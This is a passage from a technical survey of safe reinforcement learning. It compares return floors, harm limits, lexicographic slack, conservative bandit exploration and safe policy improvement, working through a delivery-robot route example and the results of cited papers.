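| What must the designer supply? | A reward that penalises harm, κ and an estimate of J* | A cost for each harm and a limit | The unsafe states, a limit and the relevant probabilities | The unsafe states and a reliable test for safe actions |
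| Does some policy always pass? | Yes, if J* isn't negative | No | No | No |
| What holds during learning? | Nothing, unless the floor applies to every policy used | Often nothing until training converges | The limit holds on each run | No violations occur |
| What if the model is wrong? | The floor may be too low or out of reach | The policy may exceed the limit | The shield may allow too much risk | The filter may miss a failure |
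| Who can bear the harm? | Anyone, if enough reward makes up for it | Anyone, up to a total | Anyone, up to a probability | Nobody, for the harms listed |

Every column depends on the designer recognising what counts as harm. If the designer overlooks pedestrians, a limit on damage to the robot protects them no better than a reward that omits them.

A harm limit can be impossible to meet. The delivery robot can always stay in the depot, but an aircraft in flight can't just stop. If even the safest policy has a 20% chance of an accident, no policy can meet a 0.5% limit. A shield's calculations show this before training begins, which is useful to the designer. A return floor can hide the same problem, because when J* is positive, the optimal policy meets the floor however dangerous it is.

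A harm limit also stays the same when unrelated rewards change, unlike the return floor, which allowed more crashes once the robot carried medicine.

Checking a harm limit without a model takes a lot of testing. By the formula in *SPoRt*, engineers need 598 runs without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the crash probability is at most 0.5%. Rare crashes also distort measurements of the return. There is a 37% chance that 100 test runs along B include no crash, in which case B's measured average is 100, which is higher than its true average.

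A return floor lets benefits to one group make up for harm to another, so faster deliveries to customers can outweigh the robot hitting a pedestrian. A separate limit restricts this trade-off, but it doesn't ensure that the risk is shared fairly. With the coin toss, people who live along route B bear all of the 0.5% risk and those along route A bear none. To protect both groups, the designer would have to set a limit for each street.

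## Reducing harm among policies that keep most of the return

A designer can also swap the roles of return and harm. The robot must keep most of the optimal return and, among the policies that do, use the one that causes the least harm:

minimise H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ κJ*

H(π) is the expected harm, which for the delivery robot is its crash probability. This is still a CMDP, but with the return as the constraint. For the two routes, the procedure works as follows:

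1. Ignore harm and find the optimal return. Always taking route B earns 99.
2. Choose the slack, which is the loss of return the designer permits. Here it is 5% of 99, or 4.95.
3. Discard every policy that averages less than 94.05.
4. Of the policies that remain, choose the one that crashes least.

A robot that takes B on a share q of its runs averages a return of 90 + 9q. That average reaches 94.05 only if q is at least 0.45, so the safest policy that meets the threshold takes B on 45% of runs and crashes on 0.45% of all runs.

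A robot that always takes B also meets the floor, but it crashes more than twice as often. The reduction in crashes comes entirely from the fourth step, which needs a measure of harm separate from the reward. The floor limits this reduction, because a higher κ forces the robot to take B more often.

### Ranked objectives

Researchers call such problems lexicographic because they rank objectives the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Under a strict ranking with return first, harm matters only when two policies earn exactly the same return, so the robot would choose B over A even if B earned just 0.01 more. Slack relaxes the ranking so that the choice among policies with nearly the best return depends on harm.

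Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced this form of slack for a car that can drive itself on main roads but needs a human driver elsewhere. The car should arrive quickly and spare a tired driver. Travel time takes priority unless the driver is tired, in which case sparing the driver does. The researchers allowed 10 seconds of slack in the expected travel time so that the car could favour roads where it can drive itself.

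This slack is additive, whereas *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains slack using a proportional example, a request to arrive "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could".

To enforce the slack, Wray and his co-authors remove actions instead of comparing whole policies. If δ is the total slack, the algorithm discards any action whose value is more than

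η = (1 − γ)δ

below that of the best action in the same state. Even if the car loses η at every step, its total discounted loss is at most η + γη + γ²η + …, which equals δ. The guarantee therefore holds from every state, not only from the start.

But this rule can be much stricter than the designer intended. If γ is 0.95, a total slack of 10 seconds allows a loss of only half a second per decision. The algorithm would reject a turn that added 8 seconds, even if the car lost no time anywhere else. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* describes slack values that preserve the guarantee as generally too tight to express what users want.

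Wray and colleagues tested the method on road maps of parts of ten American cities. Near Boston Common, the resulting policy took a direct route when the driver was alert and a longer, self-driving route when the driver was tired. They measured the method's computing time, which on an ordinary processor was 1.1 to 4.4 times that of optimising a weighted sum of the two objectives. The largest map, of New York, took about four and a half hours on the processor and under nine minutes with a graphics card.

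*Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) applies the slack to the whole policy's expected cost from the start state, as in the procedure above, and shows that the best policy may have to be random. In its example, one path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the other costs 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second path 30% of the time, which lowers the expected second cost to 0.7. A policy that always makes the same choice has to take the first path, so its second cost is 1. Methods that remove actions and then look for a fixed choice in each state cannot find the better mixture.

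The ranking matters more when there are three objectives. In one test, a simulated racing car had to, in order of priority, finish quickly, avoid changes of velocity, and avoid unsafe parts of the track. More slack on the first objective can improve the result on the second, which leaves a tighter constraint when the algorithm optimizes the third. Allowing the car more time could therefore make it enter unsafe places more often.

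Some designers want a strict ranking with no slack. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward can express such a ranking. It also shows that one fixed policy can still be optimal from every state under a strict ranking, as in ordinary MDPs. CMDPs lack this property in general.

### Side effects that the reward left out

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) used slack to reduce harms that the designer had overlooked in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*. They expanded the work in a 2022 journal article, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. The article's main example is a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as possible and dirties a rug on the way because it has no information about the rug.

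The robot first learns a penalty for each action, either from people's feedback or by exploring. It then minimises the total penalty while keeping its expected task reward within δ of the optimum. The slack δ is additive and in the same units as the task reward, so the designer doesn't have to express the value of a clean rug in seconds.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all known side effects. The algorithm computes the optimal return, disables every action that has a side effect, and computes the optimal return again. The slack is the difference between the two returns. For the two routes, disabling B lowers the optimal return from 99 to 90, so the required slack is 9, and κ can be at most 90.9%. If no policy can complete the task without side effects, the algorithm returns an infinite slack.

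The researchers tested the method on 15 × 15 grids, with five versions of each task and 100 trials. In one task, a robot pushed a box, and each move across a protected surface carried a penalty of 5 or 10. In the other, a car could splash through puddles at a cost of 1 per move or slow down at a cost of 2. A splash carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians were nearby.

With about 500 answers to random queries, the agents already caused far fewer side effects. The researchers then gave them between 40% and 100% of the calculated slack. Penalties tended to fall as the slack grew, and in these grids the agents could avoid most of the harm with little change in the cost of the tasks.

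When the whole floor was protected, no finite slack could prevent every side effect. The researchers then set the slack to 15% of the task's optimal expected cost, because the slack had usually been within 15% in cases where side effects were avoidable. This makes the constraint proportional in practice, so a task that takes 20 steps at best may take 23.

They compared their method with a weighted sum of task reward and side effects, adapted from relative reachability. The weighted sum performed poorly with learned penalties. With the true penalties, it sometimes performed nearly as well as an agent that knew every side effect in advance. The comparison is rough because they had to change the older method to fit their problem.

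The agent also learned less well when its description of its surroundings omitted the type of floor, because it couldn't tell the rug from bare boards. An error like this doesn't change the limit on lost task reward, but it removes much of the protection against harm.

The journal article restricts the method to harms that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and prioritizes the task over avoiding them. If avoiding the rug would take the robot ten times as long, its owner may prefer some dirt. When side effects are unavoidable, an earlier method by other researchers stops the robot, whereas this one continues the task and causes as few side effects as the slack allows. Continuing is reasonable when the harm is a dirty rug, but not when the robot could hurt pedestrians.

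The article also proposes that a person change the surroundings, for instance by removing the rug. It calls such a change "robust" if every policy within the slack then keeps side effects below the person's tolerance, which is also the condition for a return floor to be enough by itself. For example, if the city repaired route B so that only 0.1% of runs crashed, any choice between the two routes would meet a 0.1% limit. The article's algorithm searches for changes that reduce side effects, but it isn't guaranteed to find one that brings them within the tolerance.

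*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extended the use of slack to several agents whose actions together cause a side effect. In two test environments, side effects fell more when the agents coordinated than when they didn't.

### The same floor used for variety

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same constraint to produce varied behaviour. Its method, SMERL, trains several policies that should each earn within ε of the optimal return but visit different states. If an obstacle later blocks one path, another policy may still reach the goal.

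SMERL first trains an ordinary agent and treats its return as the optimum. During the main training, a policy earns a bonus for distinctive behaviour only while its return is above the floor. The formula sets the floor by subtracting an additive margin, ε, from the optimum, but in the main experiments the researchers set ε to 10% of the ordinary agent's return. One task had negative returns, and subtracting 10% of a negative return would put the floor above the optimum, so they presumably meant 10% of the return's absolute value.

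In that task, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" had to run to a goal. The table shows the returns of five policies from one training run, before and after the researchers applied a brief force to a joint.

| Policy | Return in training conditions | Return with a force of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −86.3 | −222.7 |
| 2 | −87.2 | −357.0 |
| 3 | −133.1 | −397.9 |
| 4 | −77.0 | −1,238.7 |
| 5 | −72.3 | −424.1 |

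Policies 1 and 4 earned similar returns in training, but the force reduced policy 4's return far more than policy 1's. A floor on the training return would barely have distinguished them. Policy 3's return also fell well short of the best policy's, which shows that switching a bonus on and off doesn't strictly enforce the floor.

Across three simulated bodies, SMERL performed at least as well as an ordinary agent when faced with obstacles, forces and motor failures, although every method failed most tests when the disturbance was large. Before each evaluation, SMERL tried all five policies once and kept the best. On a real robot, each of those trials could cause damage.

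With κ at 0.9, Zahavy and colleagues' DOMiNO method found ten ways for a simulated walker to stand, including on either leg and while stamping. Under large disturbances, the best of the ten earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as an agent trained only to maximize reward. Lowering κ allowed more variety.

Neither method uses the floor to define safety. Kumar and colleagues list safety among the risks that their method shares with other reinforcement learning. A return floor also constrains behaviour only loosely, since the same 90% floor allows both a walker that stands still and one that stamps.

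### One trade-off curve

Limiting crashes to 0.45% and maximising the return gives the same policy as requiring 95% of the return and minimising crashes. If p is the crash probability, the best average return the robot can earn is

90 + 900p, for p between 0 and 1%

A return of at least 94.05 requires p to be at least 0.45%, and if p is at most 0.45%, the return can't exceed 94.05. The solution to both problems is therefore to take B on 45% of runs.

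The same reasoning works whenever harm is an average, such as an expected cost or a probability. Suppose a policy causes the least harm among those that meet a floor on return, and some safer policy exists that falls below the floor. If another policy earned more than the floor with no more harm than the first, the robot could use that policy on most runs and the safer one on the rest. It would still meet the floor but cause less harm than the first policy, which contradicts the assumption. The first policy must therefore earn the highest return possible at its level of harm.

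Every such policy lies on a curve called the Pareto front, where improving one objective always worsens the other. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues find this front by solving a sequence of problems that each optimise one objective under constraints. With the whole curve, a designer can look at the options before choosing κ or a harm limit.

A fixed penalty for harm, such as the 900 at which the two routes tie, can't select a particular mixture of them. Similarly, in DOMiNO's tests, the results with fixed weights jumped between nearly all variety and nearly all reward, while a constraint gave intermediate results.

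The equivalence also requires that the robot can choose its route at random. If it has to use the same route on every run, the 95% floor leads to B, with a 1% crash probability, while the 0.45% limit leads to A, with a return of 90. When no policy meets the target exactly, using the floor results in more harm and a higher return than using the harm limit.

### Which quantity the designer fixes

The two approaches also differ when circumstances change. In the table, the designer keeps either the 95% floor or the 0.45% limit, and the robot uses accurate information to find the new best policy.

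| Change | Return with the 95% floor | Crashes with the 95% floor | Return with the 0.45% limit | Crashes with the 0.45% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.05 | 0.45% | 94.05 | 0.45% |
| Route B becomes three times as dangerous | 92.15 | 0.92% | 91.05 | 0.45% |
| A successful delivery by B earns 200 | 188.1 | 0.91% | 138.6 | 0.45% |
| Every run earns an extra 1,000 | 1,090 | 0% | 1,094.05 | 0.45% |

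The floor on return keeps it at or above 95% of the optimum, but crashes can double. The limit on crashes keeps them at 0.45%, but in the third row the robot gives up 30% of the optimal return.

In the last row, the floor makes the robot safer because five percent of 1,099 is enough slack to take route A every time. When the floor only determined which policies counted as safe, a large unrelated reward allowed more crashes, but here the robot uses the extra slack to avoid them.

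Errors in the estimate of J* also have the opposite effect from before. If training finds only a mediocre policy and the designer estimates J* at 94, the floor drops to 89.3 and the robot can take A on every run. If the designer overestimates J* as 104, the floor rises to 98.8 and the robot has to take B on 98% of runs.

A designer can also rank harm first and allow it some slack above its minimum. Wray and his co-authors suggest this order in their introduction, allowing some added risk in exchange for a large saving. For the delivery robot, the lowest possible crash probability is zero, so a slack of 0.45 percentage points is the same as the 0.45% limit.

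Miura and colleagues see an advantage in using slack because, under mild conditions, the problem always has a solution, which a fixed limit does not guarantee. But if the safest available policy had a 20% chance of an accident, the same slack would permit 20.45%. The designer still has to decide whether 20% is acceptable before letting the robot run.

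## Keeping a fraction of a known policy's reward while learning

A designer who doesn't know J* can often measure what an existing policy earns. A company has sales figures for its current website, and a hospital has records of how patients fared under its usual treatment. Methods for conservative exploration therefore compare the learner with a baseline policy, π_b, instead of the optimum:

J(π) ≥ (1 − α)J(π_b)

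Here α is the fraction of the baseline's return that the designer is willing to lose. If the baseline's return is positive, the baseline itself meets the safety requirement, so the learner can always fall back on it.

Keeping a fraction of the baseline's reward guarantees little if the baseline is poor. If the baseline earns half of what the optimal policy would, keeping 90% of it guarantees only 45% of the optimum. The baseline may also cause harm. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) suggests using the system a company already runs as the baseline and assumes that its actions are never risky. If that assumption is false, a learner that matches the baseline can do just as much damage.

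A harmless baseline does not guarantee a harmless learner either. If the delivery robot's baseline is the crash-free route A and α is 10%, the floor is 81. A new route that earns 100 on arrival and nothing after a crash would meet that floor even if the robot crashed on 19% of its runs.

### Conservative bandits

Researchers first studied this kind of floor in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options, called arms. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company, Zonlex, that wants to test new content for its website. Zonlex needs cash for its operations, so its revenue must never fall more than 10% below the current level. Standard bandit algorithms experiment wildly at first and could lose much more than that.

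If the current website is the default arm and earns μ₀ per round on average, the learner's total expected reward after t rounds must satisfy

total ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t for every t

The amount by which the total exceeds the right-hand side is the learner's surplus, which Wu and colleagues call the budget. Each round on the default arm adds αμ₀ to it. (As with the chemical plant that has to cover its expenses, 90% of current revenue is enough only if it pays Zonlex's bills.)

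Conservative UCB builds on a standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". UCB calculates a range of plausible average rewards for each arm and picks the arm whose range reaches highest, either because the arm has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it. Conservative UCB first selects an arm in the same way. It then checks whether the surplus would still be at least zero after playing that arm if every arm other than the default earned the lowest amount in its range. If not, it plays the default arm instead.

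Wu and colleagues measure the cost of this caution as regret, the total reward that the learner gives up compared with always playing the best arm. With K alternative arms and n rounds, the regret of ordinary UCB grows roughly as √(Kn) in the worst case. A hundred times as many rounds therefore mean only ten times as much regret, and the average loss per round shrinks to a tenth. Conservative UCB adds an extra cost of roughly

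K/(αμ₀)

apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving α doubles this cost, but the cost hardly grows with the number of rounds. A simpler approach, which plays the default arm until the surplus could cover all later losses, can multiply the regret by about 1/(αμ₀). If μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 10%, that is a factor of 20. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case, even if the constraint applies only at the end of the last round.

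In simulations, the default arm earned 0.5 on average, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. With α at 10%, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB. An older algorithm that constrains only the final total had less regret but broke the constraint in early rounds.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extended the method to choices that depend on the situation, such as which visitor is looking at the website. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes a looser version that enforces the constraint only at set checkpoints, so the surplus can be negative in between.

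### From arms to policies

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to Markov decision processes (MDPs), where actions have lasting effects. In a bandit problem, the learner can always add to its surplus by playing the default arm, but in an MDP it may already have reached a state where the baseline does badly. For example, a delivery robot that has driven into a flooded street won't earn its usual 90 just by going back to the baseline policy.

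It is also less obvious which rewards to compare. Garcelon and colleagues reject a floor on the rewards the learner actually collects, because even the optimal policy could fall below it through bad luck. (*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does use such a floor, but it assumes a default arm that always gives the same known reward, so the learner can build a surplus without relying on luck.) They also reject a floor on each policy's long-run average reward, because a policy may earn much less than that average at first.

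They settle on the expected return of the policies that the learner has chosen. For a task divided into episodes, the condition is

J(π₁) + J(π₂) + … + J(π_k) ≥ (1 − α)kJ(π_b) for every k

where π₁ is the policy used in the first episode, π₂ the policy used in the second, and so on. The condition must hold throughout learning with high probability. The algorithm enforces it as follows:

1. Use the data so far to calculate a range of plausible values for each reward and transition probability.
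2. Propose the policy that would earn the most if the true values were as favourable as these ranges allow.
3. Calculate what this policy would earn if the values were as unfavourable as the ranges allow.
4. Add this worst case to the worst-case returns of the exploratory policies already used and to the baseline's known return for each episode that used it.
5. If the total is at least (1 − α)kJ(π_b), run the proposed policy for one episode. Otherwise, run the baseline.
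6. Add the new data to the old and start again.

With episodes of fixed length, the number of episodes spent on the baseline grows only logarithmically with the total number of steps, T. The regret bound has a main term that grows as √T, as it would without the constraint, and an extra term proportional to

1/(αr(Δ + αr))

where r is the smallest reward that any action can earn, which must be positive, and Δ is how far the baseline falls short of the optimum. If the baseline is far from optimal, halving α roughly doubles this extra term. If the baseline is almost optimal, halving α roughly quadruples it.

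In tasks that never restart, the learner may spend more steps on the baseline. The number of these steps may grow as √T, although total regret still grows no faster than √T. The proof also assumes a strict form of ergodicity, in which every policy, however bad, eventually reaches every state, so no crash can be permanent. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration in such tasks needs this assumption. The version with episodes avoids it by starting each episode in the same state, so a crash in one episode doesn't carry over to the next.

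They tested the method for continuing tasks on a simulated warehouse that holds up to six items, where the manager decides each month how many to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average, 94% of the optimal 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps each, the conservative algorithm met the constraint for every α they tried. The ordinary algorithm learned faster but broke the constraint a significant share of the time in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

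### Saving up for a crash

The condition applies to the total reward so far, so good episodes can make up for bad ones. Suppose the baseline earns 100 per episode and α is 10%. The learner then has to average at least 90, and each episode in which it follows the baseline adds 10 to its surplus.

| Episodes | Policy | Return per episode | Total earned | Total required | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
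| 1–9 | Baseline | 100 | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 10 | Untested policy | 0 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 11–19 | Baseline | 100 | 1,800 | 1,710 | 90 |
| 20 | Untested policy | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |

After nine baseline episodes, the learner can run one episode with zero return, and that episode could be a crash. The algorithm isn't designed to crash, but with no information about a policy, the worst case is a return of zero. It therefore waits until the surplus could offset a complete failure before trying the policy.

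The failures can happen in a row. After 900 baseline episodes, the surplus is 9,000, enough to cover 100 failures. Once the learner has a policy that earns 120, each episode adds 30 to the surplus, so three of these episodes offset one failure.

A penalty for crashing makes the learner wait longer before it can risk a crash. If an episode with a crash counts as −900, the learner must first build up a surplus of 990, which takes 99 baseline episodes. It can then crash once in every hundred episodes instead of once in every ten.

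*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) lets the designer choose a starting reserve of reward that the learner can lose. With a reserve of 90, the learner in the example could fail in its first episode. The paper keeps this reserve separate from statistical confidence. Data from before deployment can improve the learner's estimates but doesn't add to its reserve, so years of running the baseline wouldn't allow it a long series of failures.

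*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) replaces the fraction with a logarithmic limit. In its bandit problems, the learner's total expected loss relative to the baseline can grow only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The 10% rule lets the learner fall 1,000 behind the baseline after 100 episodes and 10,000 behind after 1,000, whereas a logarithmic limit adds only a fixed amount to the permitted loss when the number of rounds grows tenfold. A learner couldn't keep failing in every tenth episode under this limit, but it might still be allowed a single bad failure.

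### A limit for each patient

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object that a running total lets a learner concentrate its experiments on one episode at a time. In medicine, an episode may be one patient's whole course of treatment. The total could then stay acceptable because nine patients did well on the usual treatment, even if a tenth was harmed by a bad one.

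They therefore give each episode its own limit. Let V(s) be the return the baseline would expect from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a once and then following the baseline. The learner has to satisfy

sum over the episode of max(V(s) − Q(s, a), 0) ≤ η

where η is the largest total loss the designer accepts. Because of the max, an action that beats the baseline doesn't make up for one that falls short of it. If η is 10 and two actions cost 4 and 3, the deficit is 7, whatever the learner gains later.

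The algorithm explores until its cautious estimate of the deficit exceeds η/2, then follows the baseline for the rest of the episode. If it always explored from the start of an episode, it would learn little about states that come late, so it stores the state where it stopped exploring. In a later episode, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again and resumes exploring there.

Xu and colleagues also address a poor baseline by recalculating it from all the data after each episode. Once the learner has good evidence for a better treatment, it has to use that treatment or one that is nearly as good, so the guarantee becomes stronger over time.

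But the guarantee assumes that no single action lowers the expected return by more than η/2, which is 5 when η is 10. This excludes a single turn of the wheel that is certain to cause a crash, so the method limits the accumulation of small losses in places where one mistake can't be catastrophic. The loss is also an average, so a small chance of a disastrous side effect barely changes it. The proof further assumes that any policy reaches any state within half an episode on average.

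The regret still grows as √N, where N is the number of episodes, but one of the √N terms is proportional to 1/η. Halving η doubles that term, so the regret added by caution keeps growing as the learner treats more patients, whereas with Conservative UCB it barely grows.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulation of sepsis treatment based on hospital data, with at least four trials per setting. The task was to choose doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The algorithm's regret levelled off about as quickly as that of an ordinary algorithm and of Garcelon and colleagues' conservative one. It met the new limit most of the time, while the other two broke it much more often. The conservative algorithm's violations are unsurprising, since it constrains only a running total.

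A second test simulated HIV treatment, where the patient's condition varies continuously, and used neural networks in place of the exact calculations. Over 1,000 episodes, the new algorithm's best returns were between 3.72 and 3.84 million for three values of η, compared with 3.82 million for ordinary Q-learning and 3.75 million for a method that never deviates from its cautious estimates. Most of these differences are within the margins of error. The new algorithm broke the limit far less often than Q-learning, so it protected the simulated patients better with little loss in the final result.

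### A floor for every episode

A simpler rule requires every policy to meet the floor by itself. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires that, with high probability, J(π_k) is at least a chosen number in every episode k. In the example, that number would be 90. A surplus from earlier episodes no longer allows the learner to fall below the floor later.

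The learner explores by mixing the baseline with an optimistic policy. EpsMix, one of the paper's two algorithms, chooses between them at random before each episode. If the baseline earns 100 and the optimistic policy might earn nothing, choosing the optimistic policy with a probability of 10% gives a worst-case expected return of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. The other algorithm, StepMix, follows the baseline for the first few steps, chooses between the two policies at random for the next step, and then follows the optimistic policy. As the learner gathers data, the worst case improves and both algorithms use the optimistic policy more.

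Li and colleagues argue that a floor for every episode has a physical meaning, such as keeping a robot undamaged while it learns to walk. A floor on the expected return cannot ensure this. In the example, the untested policy could wreck the robot every time, and the learner could still use it in one episode out of ten, the same long-run failure rate that the running total allowed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy EpsMix selects for a particular episode may be below the floor, and that the guarantee holds only on average over the random choice. In a task with only one step, StepMix makes the same random choice.

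The stricter rule, which sets a floor for every episode, still prevents long series of failures. After 900 baseline episodes, it allows about 10 failures on average in the next 100, while a rule based on the running total allows the learner to fail in all 100.

It also costs surprisingly little regret. Let ε be how far the floor lies below the baseline's return, and Δ how far the baseline lies below the optimum. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes, the regret is roughly

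√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ/ε²

The first term is the best possible even without a floor, and the second doesn't grow with the number of episodes. A lower bound that other researchers had proved for running totals has ε(ε + Δ) in place of ε². If ε is 10 and Δ is 50, the second term in Li and colleagues' bound is about six times the corresponding term in the lower bound.

In small random environments with five states and three steps per episode, neither algorithm went below the floor in 10 trials per setting, while an ordinary algorithm did so in early episodes. In another comparison, an older method for problems with cost limits kept following the baseline policy throughout, so it was safe by this definition but learned nothing useful.

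Some bandit methods apply the floor to each action and don't choose randomly between the baseline action and a different one. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) requires every action's expected reward to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. Its learner begins by making small random changes to the baseline action. If the action is a dose and the reward changes in proportion to it, a small change in dose changes the reward only slightly. The algorithm met the constraint in simulations and on film-rating data. This approach requires actions that can be blended, so it doesn't work for choices such as which of two separate routes a robot should take.

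A floor on every action can also hide harm if it applies to an average over people. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), several agents share each action but receive different rewards, and the floor applies to their average. Suppose the baseline earns each of ten agents 100. An action that gives nine of them 100 and the tenth nothing averages 90, so it passes with α at 10%, even though it leaves the tenth agent in the same position as the tenth patient.

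### Checking a policy without a model

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm needs a range of plausible values for every transition probability, which is impractical when a robot's joints can take any angle. In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) instead estimate a new policy's return from episodes that other policies have produced. Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. It averages the weighted returns and subtracts an allowance for error to get a cautious estimate.

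COPTIMIST uses this estimate to check the same running total as before. Under favourable assumptions, its regret grows as √K over K episodes, and the extra regret from caution grows only logarithmically. The method works only if the policies are similar enough for past episodes to be informative. For example, if no earlier policy took route B, reweighting old episodes provides no information about that route.

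On a small grid with a trap, with α at 10%, neither COPTIMIST nor Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm ever broke the constraint, and the latter had less regret. COPTIMIST's advantage is that it also works in continuous tasks, such as a simulated car that has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. In that task, the baseline earned 17 and α was 50%. The theoretical allowance for error was so large that learning would have taken more than 5,000 episodes, so the researchers capped the allowance at 20. The car still met the constraint throughout, but the cap removed the guarantee that it would.

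For larger problems, they replaced the weighting with neural networks that predict a policy's return. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the conservative agent stayed close to the baseline early on, while an ordinary agent fell far below it. With α at 20%, agents that controlled simulated running and hopping robots met the constraint most of the time. The networks tended to predict too high a return, so the researchers had to use a stricter floor than they wanted. Each result is an average over only three runs, and the results support the method more as a useful precaution than as a guarantee.

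### Preferences instead of rewards

Sometimes nobody can measure a reward, but people can say which of two options they prefer. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adapts the floor to this kind of feedback, which developers also use to train language models. The learner shows a user two items, such as two answers to a question, and observes which one the user picks.

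An item's score is the probability that it would beat the best item available, so no score exceeds 50%. The scores depend only on differences in quality, so adding a constant to every item's quality doesn't change them. This avoids the problem that a fraction of a reward depends on where the designer sets zero. In each round, the algorithm counts the score of the better of the two items shown, and the running total must stay at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

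A learner that falls back on the baseline learns nothing from comparing the baseline with itself. Deb and colleagues instead show the baseline next to the most informative item among those that could still turn out to be the best. They proved that when an item's quality is a weighted sum of its features, the extra regret doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

They ran two sets of simulations, each with 50 random problems of 10,000 rounds. The table gives the learner's total score as a share of the baseline's, and its regret as a multiple of the ordinary algorithm's.

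| | Weighted sums of features | More general qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Share required | 95% | 98% |
| Early share, ordinary algorithm | 83.9% | 86.2% |
| Lowest share, conservative algorithm | 99.1% | 101.4% |
| Regret, conservative algorithm | 1.39 | 2.69 |
| Regret, always using the baseline | about 4.9 | about 6.6 |

The ordinary algorithms were below the required share for roughly the first 100 and 190 rounds. The conservative ones stayed well above it, but their settings were tuned outside the range the proofs cover.

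The constraint counts only the better item in each pair, so any pair that includes the baseline passes, however bad the other item is. A user could see the usual answer next to a dangerous one, and the round would still count as at least as good as the baseline. Deb and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, which would apply the floor to every pair instead of the running total. This pair would still pass if that rule counted only the better item.

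## Guaranteeing performance from recorded data before deployment

Conservative exploration limits losses while an agent learns by acting. Sometimes an agent can't act at all until its policy is finished. A hospital won't let a program experiment with doses on patients, but it has records of past treatments. Safe policy improvement uses such records to produce a new policy that, with high probability, performs about as well as the baseline policy that collected the data, or better:

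P(J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is an additive margin and δ is the accepted probability of failure, so a δ of 0.05 means 95% confidence. "Safe" refers only to the expected return.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives two reasons for wanting this guarantee before deployment. A company may install one policy on many devices that it can't update quickly. In fields such as crop management, it may take years to find out that a policy was bad.

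### Confidence in an average and risk in a run

The probability in the formula reflects uncertainty about the environment, which the data may misrepresent, not the chance that a run goes well. The same is true of the survey's chance-constrained floor. An early draft of *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* calls this parametric uncertainty and uses "internal uncertainty" for the variation between runs in a known environment.

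Suppose the delivery robot's baseline policy takes route B on 10% of runs and route A on the rest, earning 90.9 on average and crashing on 0.1% of runs. The designer wants to know whether always taking B would earn at least as much. In each dataset below, 1% of the runs along B ended in a crash, so those runs averaged 99. With n runs along B, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence lower bound of 99 − 100√(ln 20/(2n)) on B's true average.

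| Recorded runs along B | Lower bound on B's average | At least 90.9? | Crash probability if the robot always takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | No | 1% |
| 1,000 | 95.1 | Yes | 1% |
| 100,000 | 98.6 | Yes | 1% |

More data raises the lower bound but doesn't make crashes rarer. With 1,000 or more runs, a policy that crashes ten times as often as the baseline passes the test.

A crash ruins one run, while a misleading dataset can produce a bad policy that lowers the average return on every device that uses it.

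### Setting the floor and the confidence level

The guarantee is based on the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor (2010) proposed in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. The criterion scores a policy by the expected return it reaches with a chosen probability, given the designer's beliefs about the environment. If the designer considers 100 models of the environment equally plausible and chooses a probability of 95%, the score is the policy's sixth-lowest expected return across the models, since 95 of them give at least that much. Laroche and colleagues adapt the criterion by comparing the policy with the baseline in each model.

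Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use recorded runs directly, without modelling the environment. The user chooses an absolute floor, b, and a failure probability, δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

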